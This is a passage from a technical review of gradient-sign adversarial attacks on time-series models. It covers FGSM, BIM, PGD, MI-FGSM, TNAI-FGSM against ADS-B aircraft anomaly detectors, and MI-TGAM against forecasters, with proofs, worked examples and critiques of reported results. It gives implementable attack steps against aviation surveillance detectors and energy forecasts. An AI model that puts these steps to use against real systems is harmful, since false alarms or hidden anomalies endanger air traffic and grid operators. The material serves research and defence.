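The three attacks produce the same perturbation whenever the step size is ε/K and no component of the gradient changes sign along the way. To prove this, let s be the vector of gradient signs at the clean window x, and assume that none of them is zero. Assume also that the gradient has these same signs at every point

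x + (k/K) · ε · s, for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

These points lie on the straight line from the clean window to FGSM's result.

- **FGSM** adds ε · s in one step.
- **BIM** starts at x, where the signs are s, and adds (ε/K) · s. This brings it to the next point on the line, where the signs are again s. After K such steps the perturbation is ε · s. Clipping changes nothing, because no value goes beyond ε.
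- **MI-FGSM** starts with zero momentum, so after the first gradient the momentum has signs s and the first step is the same as BIM's. If the momentum has signs s at one iteration, then shrinking it and adding another gradient with signs s leaves the signs unchanged. Every step is therefore (ε/K) · s, and the perturbation after K steps is ε · s.

The proof holds for any non-negative decay factor and for gradients of any size. It also covers relative budgets, where each step at time stamp t is multiplied by |v_t|. The loss need not be linear, because the gradient can change in size along the line as long as its signs stay the same.

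For BIM the converse is also true: with steps of ε/K, it can match FGSM's perturbation exactly only if no sign changed.

This probably explains an odd result reported by Su and colleagues. They attacked TimesNet, a convolutional forecasting model, on road traffic data, with a separate perturbation for each window. FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM each raised the mean squared error by 85.88%. The perturbations also had identical effects on three other models, changing their errors by 1.49%, −3.03% and 2.04% whichever attack was used. Four matches to two decimal places would be very unlikely if the perturbations differed substantially, though a few signs could have differed without changing the rounded figures.

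In the traffic tests with one change per time stamp, MI-FGSM also produced the same errors as FGSM and BIM. Su and colleagues do not comment on the matches or test why they occur. A simple test would be to count how many gradient components change sign between the first iteration and the last. A programming error that computed every gradient at the clean window would also produce identical scores, but it would do so on all three datasets, and the attacks differ on the other two.

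The formula for MI-FGSM printed by Su and colleagues takes each step with the old momentum, before adding the new gradient. Since the momentum starts at zero, the first step would do nothing and the attack could use only nine tenths of the budget. It would then almost certainly have scored lower than FGSM on the traffic data, but the two scores match. The code behind the results presumably updates the momentum first, as Dong and colleagues do.

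On electricity consumption data, the gradient signs evidently do change between iterations for iTransformer, a transformer-based forecasting model. With one change per time stamp, BIM raised its error by 5.8%, while FGSM and MI-FGSM both raised it by 8.7%. Momentum probably kept MI-FGSM close to the direction of the first gradients, so it ended with a perturbation similar to FGSM's and lost most of the effect of iterating.

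### PGD and the step size

The small steps that probably weakened PGD on ETT can also explain its results on the traffic data. Averaging over the random start gives the expected share, three quarters of FGSM's effect. Suppose again that no gradient changes sign, and that a value starts at u and should move up.

- If u is positive, the value reaches the edge of the budget and clipping holds it at ε.
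- If u is negative, the value ends at u + ε. Such values are spread evenly between 0 and ε, with an average of ε/2.

Each case has a probability of one half, so the average final change is ½ · ε + ½ · ε/2 = 0.75ε.

The table compares the expected share with the white-box results of Su and colleagues on the traffic data. The first three rows come from the tests with one change per time stamp, and the last from the test in which each window had its own perturbation. FreTS is a model built from simple feed-forward layers.

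| Model | FGSM | PGD | PGD as a share of FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.75 |
| TimesNet | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0.74 |
| iTransformer | 4.1% | 3.1% | 0.76 |
| TimesNet, separate perturbations | 85.88% | 59.57% | 0.69 |

The first three rows fit closely. The lower share in the last row makes sense because that attack is much stronger. Part of the rise in squared error grows with the square of the perturbation, and 0.75² is 0.56, so a strong attack should give a share between 0.56 and 0.75.

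The error of the fourth model, a recurrent network called SegRNN, rose by 0.3% under FGSM and fell by 0.8% under PGD, which seems not to fit the pattern. But SegRNN's error on clean data may be a poor baseline, because an attack based on Bayesian optimisation lowered the model's error by 3.8% while changing the other three models' errors by less than half a per cent. Measured from that lower level, PGD raised SegRNN's error about 0.71 times as much as FGSM did.

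The steps therefore need to cover more distance. If K steps can cover a total distance of ρε, with ρ between 0 and 2, the average final change is (ρ − ρ²/4) · ε. This is 0.75ε at ρ = 1, 0.94ε at ρ = 1.5 and the full ε at ρ = 2.

This matters when PGD is the baseline, because an attack whose only advantage is using its full budget will appear to beat PGD with steps of ε/K by a third. The same step size can also make BIM's changes smaller. If a value's gradient points the other way on three of ten steps, the value changes by only 0.4ε, because each backward step cancels a forward one. Momentum prevents many of these backward steps, so MI-FGSM can beat BIM partly by making larger changes. Dong and colleagues mention the larger changes as one possible reason for better transfer. A fair comparison would tune the step size for each attack and report the average size of the final changes along with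 the success rates.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) questioned the rule α = ε/K in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*. They attacked images using MI-FGSM combined with random input transformations and gradient smoothing. For a budget of 16, they tried step sizes from 1.6 to 16 and ran the attack for 50 iterations instead of the usual ten. Averaged over the step sizes, the longer runs raised success against ordinary target models by 6.9%. Large steps worked better against these models, and small steps against models trained to resist attacks. With more iterations, success against the resistant models first rose and then fell, which Xie and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the surrogate. The best setting therefore depends on the target, which a black-box attacker may know little about.

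### Looking ahead

MI-FGSM computes the gradient at the current point, although the momentum is about to move the input further. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a version, NI-FGSM, that computes the gradient at a point further along:

x + δᵏ + α · μ · mᵏ

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. If the loss starts to fall just ahead, the attack can begin to turn one step earlier, which would shorten the delay in the harmful example above. In the 2019 experiments, which used images, the attack succeeded more often than earlier ones, including against models trained to resist such attacks.

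The size of the look-ahead depends on whether each gradient is divided by the sum or the mean of its absolute values. With the sum, the components of one gradient in a window of 96 values have an average size of 1/96. Even after ten iterations, the average component of the momentum is at most about 0.1, so the look-ahead covers at most about a tenth of a step. Dividing by the mean would make it 96 times longer. The choice does not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the momentum.

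### Convergence

No proof shows how close MI-FGSM comes to the largest loss within the budget. *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (Long, Tao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the existing theory of momentum does not apply because proofs for the heavy-ball method generally require the momentum parameter to rise or fall steadily over the iterations, while attackers keep μ constant. Taking the sign and clipping the result further complicate the analysis. A sign step stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, so the attack can step back and forth across a maximum indefinitely.

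Long and colleagues propose an attack that avoids these problems. It sets the momentum parameter from the size of recent gradients, and it divides each gradient component by a running average of its size instead of taking its sign. They prove that the average gap between the loss reached and the best possible loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K.

The proof assumes that the negative of the loss is convex, so the loss has a single peak. Attacks on real models rarely meet this condition. Even for a linear forecaster, the squared error is itself convex, like a bowl. The loss is then largest at a corner of the budget, where every value has moved by the full ε, and steps of constant size can reach that corner. The theorem also covers only the model that supplies the gradients, not transfer to other models.

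### Later variants

Researchers have continued to modify both the sign and the starting momentum. The winning team in the targeted track of the 2017 competition had already replaced the sign by rounding each component of the momentum to a whole number between −2 and 2. Input values with little accumulated gradient stayed the same, and those with a lot moved two steps at once. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the sign as one way of scaling the gradient and bases the scaling on momentum instead.

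*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes two other changes to MI-FGSM. One supplies momentum at the start, so that the first gradient does not set the direction alone. The other corrects each gradient using gradients sampled around the input, an idea that TNAI-FGSM adapts to neighbouring time steps. All of these variants come from work on images, which have no overlapping windows. Su and colleagues keep the momentum step of MI-FGSM almost unchanged but change the gradient that goes into it by first summing over all the windows that contain a time stamp.

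## Combining neighbouring time steps: TNAI-FGSM

Momentum adds up gradients over iterations but treats each time stamp separately. TNAI-FGSM (Time Neighborhood Accumulation Iteration Fast Gradient Sign Method), a 2024 attack on detectors of false aircraft signals, also averages the gradients of nearby time stamps. Researchers use "neighbourhood" for at least five different things, and here it means nearby time stamps.

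### Five meanings of "neighbourhood"

In the broadest sense, the neighbourhood of a window is the set of all inputs within the budget. The word can also mean a sample of points around the current input. Write zᵏ for the input at iteration k and g(z) for the gradient of the loss at z. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add random noise u₁, …, u_N to the current input and compute

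vᵏ = (1/N) · [g(zᵏ + u₁) + … + g(zᵏ + u_N)] − g(zᵏ)

Wang and He call vᵏ the gradient variance, although it is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. At the next iteration, the attack adds vᵏ to the new gradient before updating the momentum. If the gradient has barely changed, the new gradient nearly cancels the −g(zᵏ) term in vᵏ, leaving roughly the average gradient of the sampled points. Wang and He used 20 points with noise of up to 1.5ε, so practically all the points lay outside the budget. This is allowed because the attack uses only their gradients.

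Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, place the points on a line instead. The line runs through the current input in the direction of the previous average gradient ḡᵏ⁻¹:

ḡᵏ = (1/N) · [g(zᵏ + c₁ḡᵏ⁻¹) + … + g(zᵏ + c_Nḡᵏ⁻¹)]

They used 11 points, with coefficients c between −7 and 7, and found that this worked better than sampling at random.

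For images, the neighbourhood may be the pixels around a given pixel. Wang, Yan and Wei (2022), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum*, pad the image at random and shrink it back to its original size, which shifts its contents slightly. With n such transformations H₁, …, H_n, the attack uses

gˢ = (1/n) · [∇J(H₁(zᵏ)) + … + ∇J(H_n(zᵏ))]

where each gradient is with respect to the untransformed image. They describe this as gathering gradients from surrounding pixels. Strictly, the formula averages each pixel's own gradient over n shifted copies of the image. The translation-invariant method, which Wang and He used in some of their tests, comes closer to averaging across pixels. It computes one gradient and blurs it with a kernel of 7 by 7 pixels.

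The sampled and spatial methods all improved transfer from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2. Variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 42.4% to 68.1%, and enhanced momentum raised it from 42.0% to 69.9%. The spatial-momentum experiments also tested averaging and momentum separately. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2 trained to resist attacks |
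|---|---|---|
| BIM | 21.9 | 5.4 |
| BIM with spatial averaging | 53.8 | 20.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 47.9 | 18.7 |
| MI-FGSM with spatial averaging | 76.1 | 48.0 |

Averaging and momentum each helped alone, and combining them helped more. However, averaging over 12 transformations takes 12 gradients per iteration, and BIM and MI-FGSM did not get the same amount of computation.

TNAI-FGSM defines the neighbourhood of a time stamp as the time stamps just before and after it, so averaging over the neighbourhood mixes the gradients of different observations. Su and colleagues instead use the overlapping windows that contain the time stamp, and add up the gradients that these windows give for the same observation.

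### Aircraft signals and their detectors

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced TNAI-FGSM in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep-Learning-Based Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Models*. Aircraft use Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) to broadcast their position, altitude, velocity and heading about once a second. Ground stations pass the messages to air traffic control, and nearby aircraft can receive them directly. The messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker with a software-defined radio can alter or invent them.

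Encryption would require changing the ADS-B protocol. Multilateration, another safeguard, calculates an aircraft's position from the arrival times of its signal, but it needs several ground stations. An anomaly detector at the receiving end works without a protocol change or several ground stations. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) recommends such detectors even where authentication exists, because they can catch false messages that get past it.

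Luo and colleagues attacked four unsupervised detectors, which learn without labelled examples of anomalies. Two, an LSTM and a GRU, predict the next record from earlier ones and compare the prediction with the message that arrives. The other two, an LSTM encoder-decoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE), compress a stretch of flight data and try to reconstruct it.

Support vector data description sets the threshold for the prediction or reconstruction error. It fits a small sphere, with centre c and radius R, around the training errors and allows a few to fall outside with a penalty. The detector raises an alarm for a new error D when ‖D − c‖ > R.

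### False alarms and hidden anomalies

In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) call an attack that causes false alarms an availability attack, and one that hides an anomaly an evasion attack. In air traffic, a false alarm could lead a pilot to change course or make an emergency landing, while a hidden anomaly could leave a false position uncorrected.

Gradient-sign attacks on time series detectors predate TNAI-FGSM. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) ran FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.1 on standardised data. One target was CLMPPCA, a detector that monitored the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5. For one of the satellite's subsystems, the prediction error rose from 0.081 to 1.708 under FGSM and to 3.391 under PGD. When the gradients came from a simpler surrogate, the error reached 0.616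 under FGSM and 1.630 under PGD. In the white-box tests, the error always exceeded the threshold, so the detector flagged everything. The detector's developers reproduced the attack and took the system offline while they looked for a defence.

Tariq and colleagues also attacked MTAD-GAT, a detector based on graph neural networks. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On data from a Mars rover, PGD lowered the score from 0.950 to 0.687 when it used the detector's own gradients and to 0.727 when it used a surrogate's. PGD did more damage than FGSM in every transfer they reported.

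More recent attacks use a different kind of budget. Liu and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by dynamic time warping, which matches each time step with nearby ones before adding up the differences. Under this measure, a series that is slightly early or late still counts as close to the original. On one benchmark, an attack with this budget reduced the F1 score of the COUTA detector from 0.682 to 0.084. Their defence scores many noisy copies of the input and takes the median. With it, F1 was 0.948 under the same attack. The attack's budget was larger than the average size of change that the defence is guaranteed to withstand, so a stronger attack within that budget might still succeed.

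*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) gives one reason why an attacker may be able to hide an anomaly. Some autoencoders perfectly reconstruct even data far from anything in the training set, and an attacker can aim for regions where this happens.

### The algorithm

Luo and colleagues treat a flight as a series of M records, each with five features: latitude, longitude, altitude, velocity and heading. The attacker chooses a step size α, a number of iterations K and a range r, which is the number of time stamps to include on each side. (Luo and colleagues write L for this range.)

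1. Start from the original series, with an accumulated gradient Gᵏₜ of zero at every time stamp t.
2. At iteration k, compute the gradient gᵏₜ of the loss for each time stamp.
3. Average it with the gradients of the r time stamps on either side: hᵏₜ = (gᵏₜ₋ᵣ + … + gᵏₜ + … + gᵏₜ₊ᵣ) / (2r + 1).
4. Divide the average by the sum of its absolute values and add it to the accumulated gradient: Gᵏ⁺¹ₜ = Gᵏₜ + hᵏₜ / ‖hᵏₜ‖₁.
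5. Move the record at time stamp t by α · sign(Gᵏ⁺¹ₜ).
6. Repeat from step 2 until K iterations are complete.

Step 4 is the momentum update of MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1. The algorithm has no clipping, but the main experiments use 50 steps of 0.001, so the total perturbation cannot exceed the budget of 0.05.

The experiments use r = 6, so each average covers 13 records. With records ten seconds apart, the average runs from a minute before a record to a minute after it. Adjacent averages share 12 of their 13 gradients, so the attack tends to shift long stretches of the flight data in the same direction.

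If one backward pass supplies the gradients for all time stamps, the averaging adds almost no computation. Luo and colleagues generated 100 adversarial samples in 5.63 seconds and concluded that the attack is fast enough for live broadcasts. On live data, it would still need the r records that follow the one under attack.

### One iteration on a short series

Suppose a series has five time stamps and one feature, with a range of r = 1 and a step size of 0.001. The first and last time stamps each have only one neighbour, so the average there covers two gradients.

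| Time stamp | Gradient | Average with neighbours | BIM's step | TNAI-FGSM's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.10 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The third gradient is negative, but its neighbours outweigh it, so TNAI-FGSM moves the third value up. By the linear estimate, BIM's step raises the loss by 0.0020 and TNAI-FGSM's by 0.0014. TNAI-FGSM can never beat BIM on this estimate, because BIM's step has the largest possible linear gain. Averaging can only help if the negative gradient is a local irregularity that disappears after a few steps or is absent in a target model.

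Averaging is harmful when opposite signs at neighbouring time stamps carry real information. Suppose a detector predicts the next position by continuing the aircraft's latest movement in a straight line. Its prediction for time stamp t + 1 is 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and its error is

xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁

The derivatives of this error are 1, −2 and 1. BIM would move the middle value in the opposite direction to the other two and change the error by up to 4ε. The average of the three derivatives is zero, and moving the three values together leaves the error unchanged. TNAI-FGSM is therefore better suited to detectors that react to a sustained shift than to those that react to sudden changes.

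Luo and colleagues argue that FGSM and BIM ignore the correlation between successive records and that averaging takes it into account. But the gradient of a recurrent network already includes the effect of each record on later predictions. The averaging step also uses no correlation measured from the data and gives all 13 gradients equal weight, whether the aircraft is cruising or turning.

### Points the formulas leave open

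The printed formulas are ambiguous about which gradients the attacker should average. "The gradient of the loss function at time t" could mean the derivative of the total loss with respect to the record at t, or the gradient of the error the model makes at t. The worked example uses the first reading, which fits Luo and colleagues' description of an average gradient over time.

The normalisation is also ambiguous. If ‖hᵏₜ‖₁ covers only the features at time stamp t, then with a single feature each normalised average is +1 or −1, and the accumulated gradient depends only on the signs. An average of 0.40 followed by one of −0.01 would cancel exactly, leaving the value unchanged at the second step. If the sum runs over the whole series, as in MI-FGSM, the larger gradient outweighs the smaller one. With five features, the two readings differ less, but the choice could still change the result.

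Luo and colleagues give no rule for the first and last six records, which lack some neighbours. They also treat the flight as a single input and do not explain how to combine gradients if the detector processes it in overlapping windows.

The units of the budget are also unclear, because the paper does not describe how the data were scaled. A change of 0.05 degrees in latitude would move an aircraft about 5.6 kilometres, while a change of 0.05 feet or metres in altitude would be negligible. The budget therefore only makes sense on scaled data, and the perturbation's practical size depends on the scaling.

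The printed formula for BIM, the main baseline, contains a harmless error. It clips each new value to within ε of the previous iterate, whereas Baronov and colleagues clip to within ε of the original series. With a step of 0.001 and an ε of 0.05, the printed clipping has no effect, but fifty steps can change a value by at most 0.05, so the attack stays within the budget.

### White-box results

The training data were 50 flights from OpenSky, a public archive of ADS-B messages, and the test data were 40 more. Each flight had between 200 and 1,000 records and ran from take-off to descent. Luo and colleagues left the first half of each test flight normal and simulated an anomaly in the second half. The four kinds of anomaly were random errors in position, a gradual distortion of velocity, a gradual distortion of altitude, and the disappearance of the aircraft from the surveillance system.

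On one flight with 121 normal records and random position errors in the second half, the VAE raised 5 false alarms without an attack, 29 under FGSM, 74 under BIM and 121 under TNAI-FGSM. The table gives averages over the 40 flights and four kinds of anomaly at ε = 0.05. The first figure in each pair is the percentage of normal records the detector flagged, and the second is the percentage of anomalous records it missed.

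| Detector | No attack | FGSM | BIM | TNAI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4.93 / 7.71 | 25.75 / 6.83 | 60.59 / 5.29 | 91.05 / 2.44 |
| LSTM | 9.08 / 10.73 | 52.13 / 3.71 | 85.11 / 2.85 | 94.46 / 2.73 |
| GRU | 9.02 / 10.89 | 50.32 / 3.84 | 83.35 / 2.93 | 92.75 / 2.82 |
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 7.91 / 8.60 | 35.99 / 7.14 | 67.35 / 5.48 | 90.95 / 3.55 |

TNAI-FGSM caused the most false alarms on every detector. It beat BIM by about 9 points on the LSTM and GRU, 24 on the encoder-decoder and 30 on the VAE.

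None of the attacks hid anomalies, although Luo and colleagues list this as one of the attacker's two goals. The detectors missed fewer anomalies under attack than without one. Luo and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made anomalous data look even more anomalous, as raising the prediction or reconstruction error would. In their formulas, however, the loss depends on the correct label, normal or anomalous, and raising it should have made some anomalies look normal. The results therefore indicate that the attacks raised the error for normal and anomalous records alike.

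This makes the accuracy figures less informative. Half of the test records are anomalous, so a detector that flags everything is still 50% accurate. TNAI-FGSM reduced accuracy to between 51% and 53% on all four detectors, close to the 50% minimum that false alarms alone can produce. FGSM and BIM also reduced accuracy to around 50%, but TNAI-FGSM has the advantage of needing a smaller perturbation. On the VAE, accuracy levelled off at a perturbation budget of about 0.05 for TNAI-FGSM, 0.07 for BIM and 0.08 for FGSM.

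### Transfer from the LSTM

To test transfer, Luo and colleagues built perturbations on the LSTM with ε = 0.07 and tried them on the other three detectors. The table shows the decrease in accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack built on the LSTM | GRU | LSTM encoder-decoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.63 | 17.41 | 14.24 |
| BIM | 23.54 | 21.74 | 17.48 |
| TNAI-FGSM | 36.87 | 35.38 | 28.53 |

TNAI-FGSM had the largest effect on all three targets. Luo and colleagues do not state whether the figures are percentage points. If they are, false alarms alone could lower the GRU's accuracy by at most about 40 points and the VAE's by about 44. TNAI-FGSM would then have achieved 92% of the maximum decrease on the GRU and 65% on the VAE, compared with 59% and 40% for BIM.

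These conditions favoured transfer because the detectors were trained on the same flights, and the encoder-decoder and the VAE also contain LSTM or GRU layers. BIM transferred better than FGSM, as it did in other tests between neural networks trained on the same data. Luo and colleagues used only one surrogate and one budget, and did not test random noise of the same size.

The settings of the iterative attacks are also uncertain. Fifty steps of 0.001 add up to only 0.05, so BIM and TNAI-FGSM would have needed more or larger steps to use the whole budget of 0.07. Luo and colleagues do not report using either. If they used neither, the two attacks beat FGSM with less than three quarters of its budget.

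### What causes the improvement

Luo and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to combining neighbouring time steps, and the better transfer to accumulation over iterations. They say accumulation stabilises the update direction and helps the attack escape poor local optima. Wang and He had given the same two reasons for variance tuning in almost the same words.

The experiments do not test this explanation. One could measure stability, for example, by counting how many signs change from one iteration to the next. The spatial-momentum researchers compared gradient directions during their attacks and found them more alike when they used both averaging and momentum. Luo and colleagues report no such measurement, and higher success does not show that the direction was more stable.

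They also did not compare TNAI-FGSM with MI-FGSM, which is missing from their references although it had been public since 2017. TNAI-FGSM differs from BIM in two ways, the neighbourhood and the accumulation, and no experiment tests them separately. The whole improvement in the transfer table could come from momentum, which roughly doubled BIM's transfer rates on images.

The white-box results also suggest, though less directly, that TNAI-FGSM's lead over BIM comes from momentum. Averaging over neighbours lowers the linear gain of a step or leaves it unchanged, so the lead must come from how the attack develops over its 50 steps. BIM did far better than FGSM on these detectors, so many gradients must have changed sign along the way, and momentum is designed for this situation. Averaging may also have helped by pushing whole stretches of the flight in one direction, if the detectors react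 to sustained shifts.

One of Luo and colleagues' tests comes close to isolating the neighbourhood's contribution. They varied the range of the neighbourhood and found that accuracy fell most at r = 6 and less with wider or narrower ranges. At r = 0 there is no averaging, and TNAI-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM with a decay factor of 1, apart from normalisation. Comparing r = 0 with r = 6 would measure the neighbourhood's contribution, but they do not discuss r = 0. They also do not say whether they chose r = 6 on the same flights they used for the main results.

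### Adversarial training and later work

Luo and colleagues tried to protect the detectors by adversarial training, which adds attacked data to the training set. They added 20 of the 40 attacked test flights and tested on the other 20. Accuracy under TNAI-FGSM rose from 51–53% to 75–78%, which was still 12 to 16 points below the accuracy without an attack. Accuracy recovered to about 83% under BIM and to 84–89% under FGSM.

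An unsupervised detector learns to treat its training data as normal, and half of each added flight contained a simulated anomaly. Luo and colleagues do not say whether they removed the anomalous halves, or whether they computed new perturbations against the retrained detectors, as a real attacker with white-box access would. Perturbations made for the old detectors would make the defence look stronger than it is. *ARTA* avoids this problem by training the detector together with a second network that keeps searching for small changes that raise the current detector's anomaly score.

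No independent replication or later use of TNAI-FGSM appears to have been published by October 2026. Anyone replicating it would have to choose how to scale the data, which normalisation to use and how to handle the ends of the series. In *ADS-Bpois*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data instead of the input, on the same type of detector.

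## Summing gradients over overlapping windows: MI-TGAM

MI-TGAM, which Su and colleagues introduced in February 2026 to attack forecasting models, adds up each observation's gradients across the overlapping windows that contain it.

With windows of 96 values, one observation can appear in up to 96 windows, so an attacker who perturbs each window separately can get up to 96 different changes for it. An attacker who intercepts the input before every forecast could apply them all, though a system that kept its earlier inputs could notice that an old reading kept changing. An attacker who tampers with a meter or a stored record must choose one change, and Su and colleagues point out that earlier work gives no rule for choosing it.

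The difficulty grows with the number of forecasts. On hourly data, a forecaster that runs once a day uses each observation in four windows, while one that runs every 96 hours uses it once. Su and colleagues study the hardest case, in which the forecaster runs at every time stamp.

### One change per time stamp

A temporally unified perturbation assigns a single change pₜ to each time stamp t, and every window containing t receives that change. The change at position l of window n is therefore

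δ(n, l) = p(n + l − 1), with |pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

where vₜ is the observed value. If the series has several variables, each variable has its own change and its own limit.

This leaves the attacker far fewer changes to choose. In the earlier example of 1,000 time stamps and 809 windows, an attacker who perturbs each window separately chooses 809 × 96 = 77,664 changes. A unified perturbation has only 904, one for each time stamp used as an input, because the last 96 serve only as values to predict.

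Researchers attacking self-driving cars had dealt with the inconsistency between windows in 2022. Su and colleagues describe it as overlooked, which may be true of forecasting in general. Trajectory predictors use a nearby vehicle's recent positions to predict where it will go, and they run again at every frame. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) used one perturbation for all the overlapping histories in up to three seconds of frames. The average prediction error fell as the attack covered more frames, because the same changes had to work for all of them. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) built a single altered trajectory by adding up the losses of consecutive predictions. Su and colleagues maximise essentially the same sum, but over a whole test series.

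### TGSM: one step on the summed gradient

Write c(n, t) for the derivative of window n's loss with respect to the observation at time stamp t. A change at t affects only the windows that contain it, so the total loss over all windows changes at the rate

gₜ = c(t − L + 1, t) + … + c(t, t)

This sum has L terms in the middle of the series and fewer near the ends. If there are N windows and N is at least L, time stamp t appears in t windows near the start and in N + L − t near the end, so the first and last time stamps each appear in only one.

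The timestamp-wise gradient sign method (TGSM) takes one step along the sign of this sum:

pₜ = ε · |vₜ| · sign(gₜ)

TGSM is FGSM applied to the whole series, using the total loss instead of one window's loss. The linear argument for FGSM therefore also applies to TGSM, so no other unified perturbation within the budget has a larger predicted gain.

Suppose a forecaster with L = 3 reads a series of five time stamps in three windows. The table gives the derivatives for each window. The example uses an absolute budget ε to keep the figures simple.

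| Time stamp | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Sum | Unified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | | | +0.2 | +ε |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | | −0.2 | −ε |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +ε |
| 4 | | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +ε |
| 5 | | | +0.6 | +0.6 | +ε |

At time stamp 3, attacking each window separately would change the same observation by +ε in window 1 and by −ε in windows 2 and 3. TGSM adds ε in all three windows because window 1's derivative, +0.5, is larger in magnitude than the sum of the other two. This shared change lowers the predicted loss of windows 2 and 3, but raises that of window 1 by more than the two decreases combined.

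Separate attacks have a predicted gain of 2.5ε over the three windows, which is ε times the sum of all the absolute derivatives. The unified perturbation has a predicted gain of only 1.5ε. It can match separate attacks on this estimate only if, at every time stamp, the derivatives from all the windows containing it have the same sign.

TGSM needs only one backward pass per window. Every change starts at zero, so all the derivatives are taken at the same clean windows, and a single pass computes a window's derivatives at all L positions. Su and colleagues count L passes per window because they treat each time stamp as a separate problem.

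### Adding iterations and momentum

The timestamp-wise gradient accumulation method (TGAM) repeats the step and recomputes the gradients each time. MI-TGAM adds momentum, as in MI-FGSM. It works as follows, with corrections explained below.

1. Start with a change pₜ = 0 and a momentum ωₜ = 0 at every time stamp.
2. At iteration k, add the current changes to the series and cut it into windows.
3. Compute the loss gradient for every window by backpropagation.
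4. At each time stamp, add up the derivatives from all windows that contain it, which gives gₜᵏ.
5. Update the momentum: ωₜᵏ⁺¹ = μ · ωₜᵏ + gₜᵏ / ‖gₜᵏ‖₁.
6. Move pₜ by α · |vₜ| · sign(ωₜᵏ⁺¹) and clip it to between −ε · |vₜ| and ε · |vₜ|.
7. Repeat from step 2 until K iterations are complete.

Each iteration needs one backward pass per window, as in BIM, and the other steps add little computation. For 809 windows and ten iterations, the attacker runs 8,090 passes. BIM can finish one window before starting the next, but MI-TGAM has to process the whole series before it changes any value.

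The printed formula for step 6 multiplies by vₜ instead of |vₜ|, which would cancel much of the attack on normalised data. MI-TGAM raised the error of every model in the white-box tests, so the code probably uses absolute values or applies the budget to raw readings that are never negative.

The printed step also uses the old momentum, as in Su and colleagues' formula for MI-FGSM, so an attack with K = 1 would leave the series unchanged. But they report a strong attack at K = 1, so their code must update the momentum first.

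Step 5 divides by a sum over the variables at one time stamp, so with a single variable only the sign of each gradient matters, as in one reading of TNAI-FGSM's formula. In the earlier example of a reversal, gradients of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.2 let MI-FGSM raise a value to ε. Normalising them separately at each time stamp gives a momentum of 1, 0 and −1, so the value rises by one step, stays there for a step and then returns to zero. The datasets in the experiments have several variables, so the sizes of their gradients still matter, but anyone attacking a single meter would have to choose a normalisation deliberately.

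The sum at one time stamp also depends on up to L + H − 1 later observations (191 when L = H = 96), which an attacker on a live stream does not have. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, assume access only to a recent sliding window. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) replaces the unknown future values in the loss with the model's own forecast.

### White-box results

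Su and colleagues trained FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer on 70% of each of their three datasets, then attacked the models on the 20% they had set aside for testing. Every attack could change each value by at most 10%, and the iterative attacks took ten steps.

The rivals included FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM and an attack based on Bayesian optimisation. Three more came from work on forecasting:

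- **ATSG** dates from 2022. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, group it with FGSM as an attack that computes the gradient once and changes every value. A variant measures importance to keep the perturbation smaller.
- **ADJM**, from 2024, is a gradient attack on wind power forecasts that selects which points to change and in which direction.
- **TCA**, from 2025, bases its changes on temporal characteristics of the series.

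All eight competing methods perturb each window separately. To make the changes consistent across overlapping windows, Su and colleagues picked one window at random for each time stamp and used its change.

The table shows the percentage increase in mean squared error when each model was attacked using its own gradients. The first figure is for MI-TGAM and the second is for the best rival attack on that model.

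| Data | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 10.5 / 7.1 | 10.6 / 6.6 | 13.8 / 7.2 | 8.1 / 4.7 |
| Electricity | 15.5 / 8.8 | 14.8 / 8.6 | 24.2 / 8.1 | 55.6 / 8.7 |
| Road traffic | 8.5 / 4.8 | 4.0 / 0.3 | 15.5 / 3.8 | 11.4 / 4.1 |

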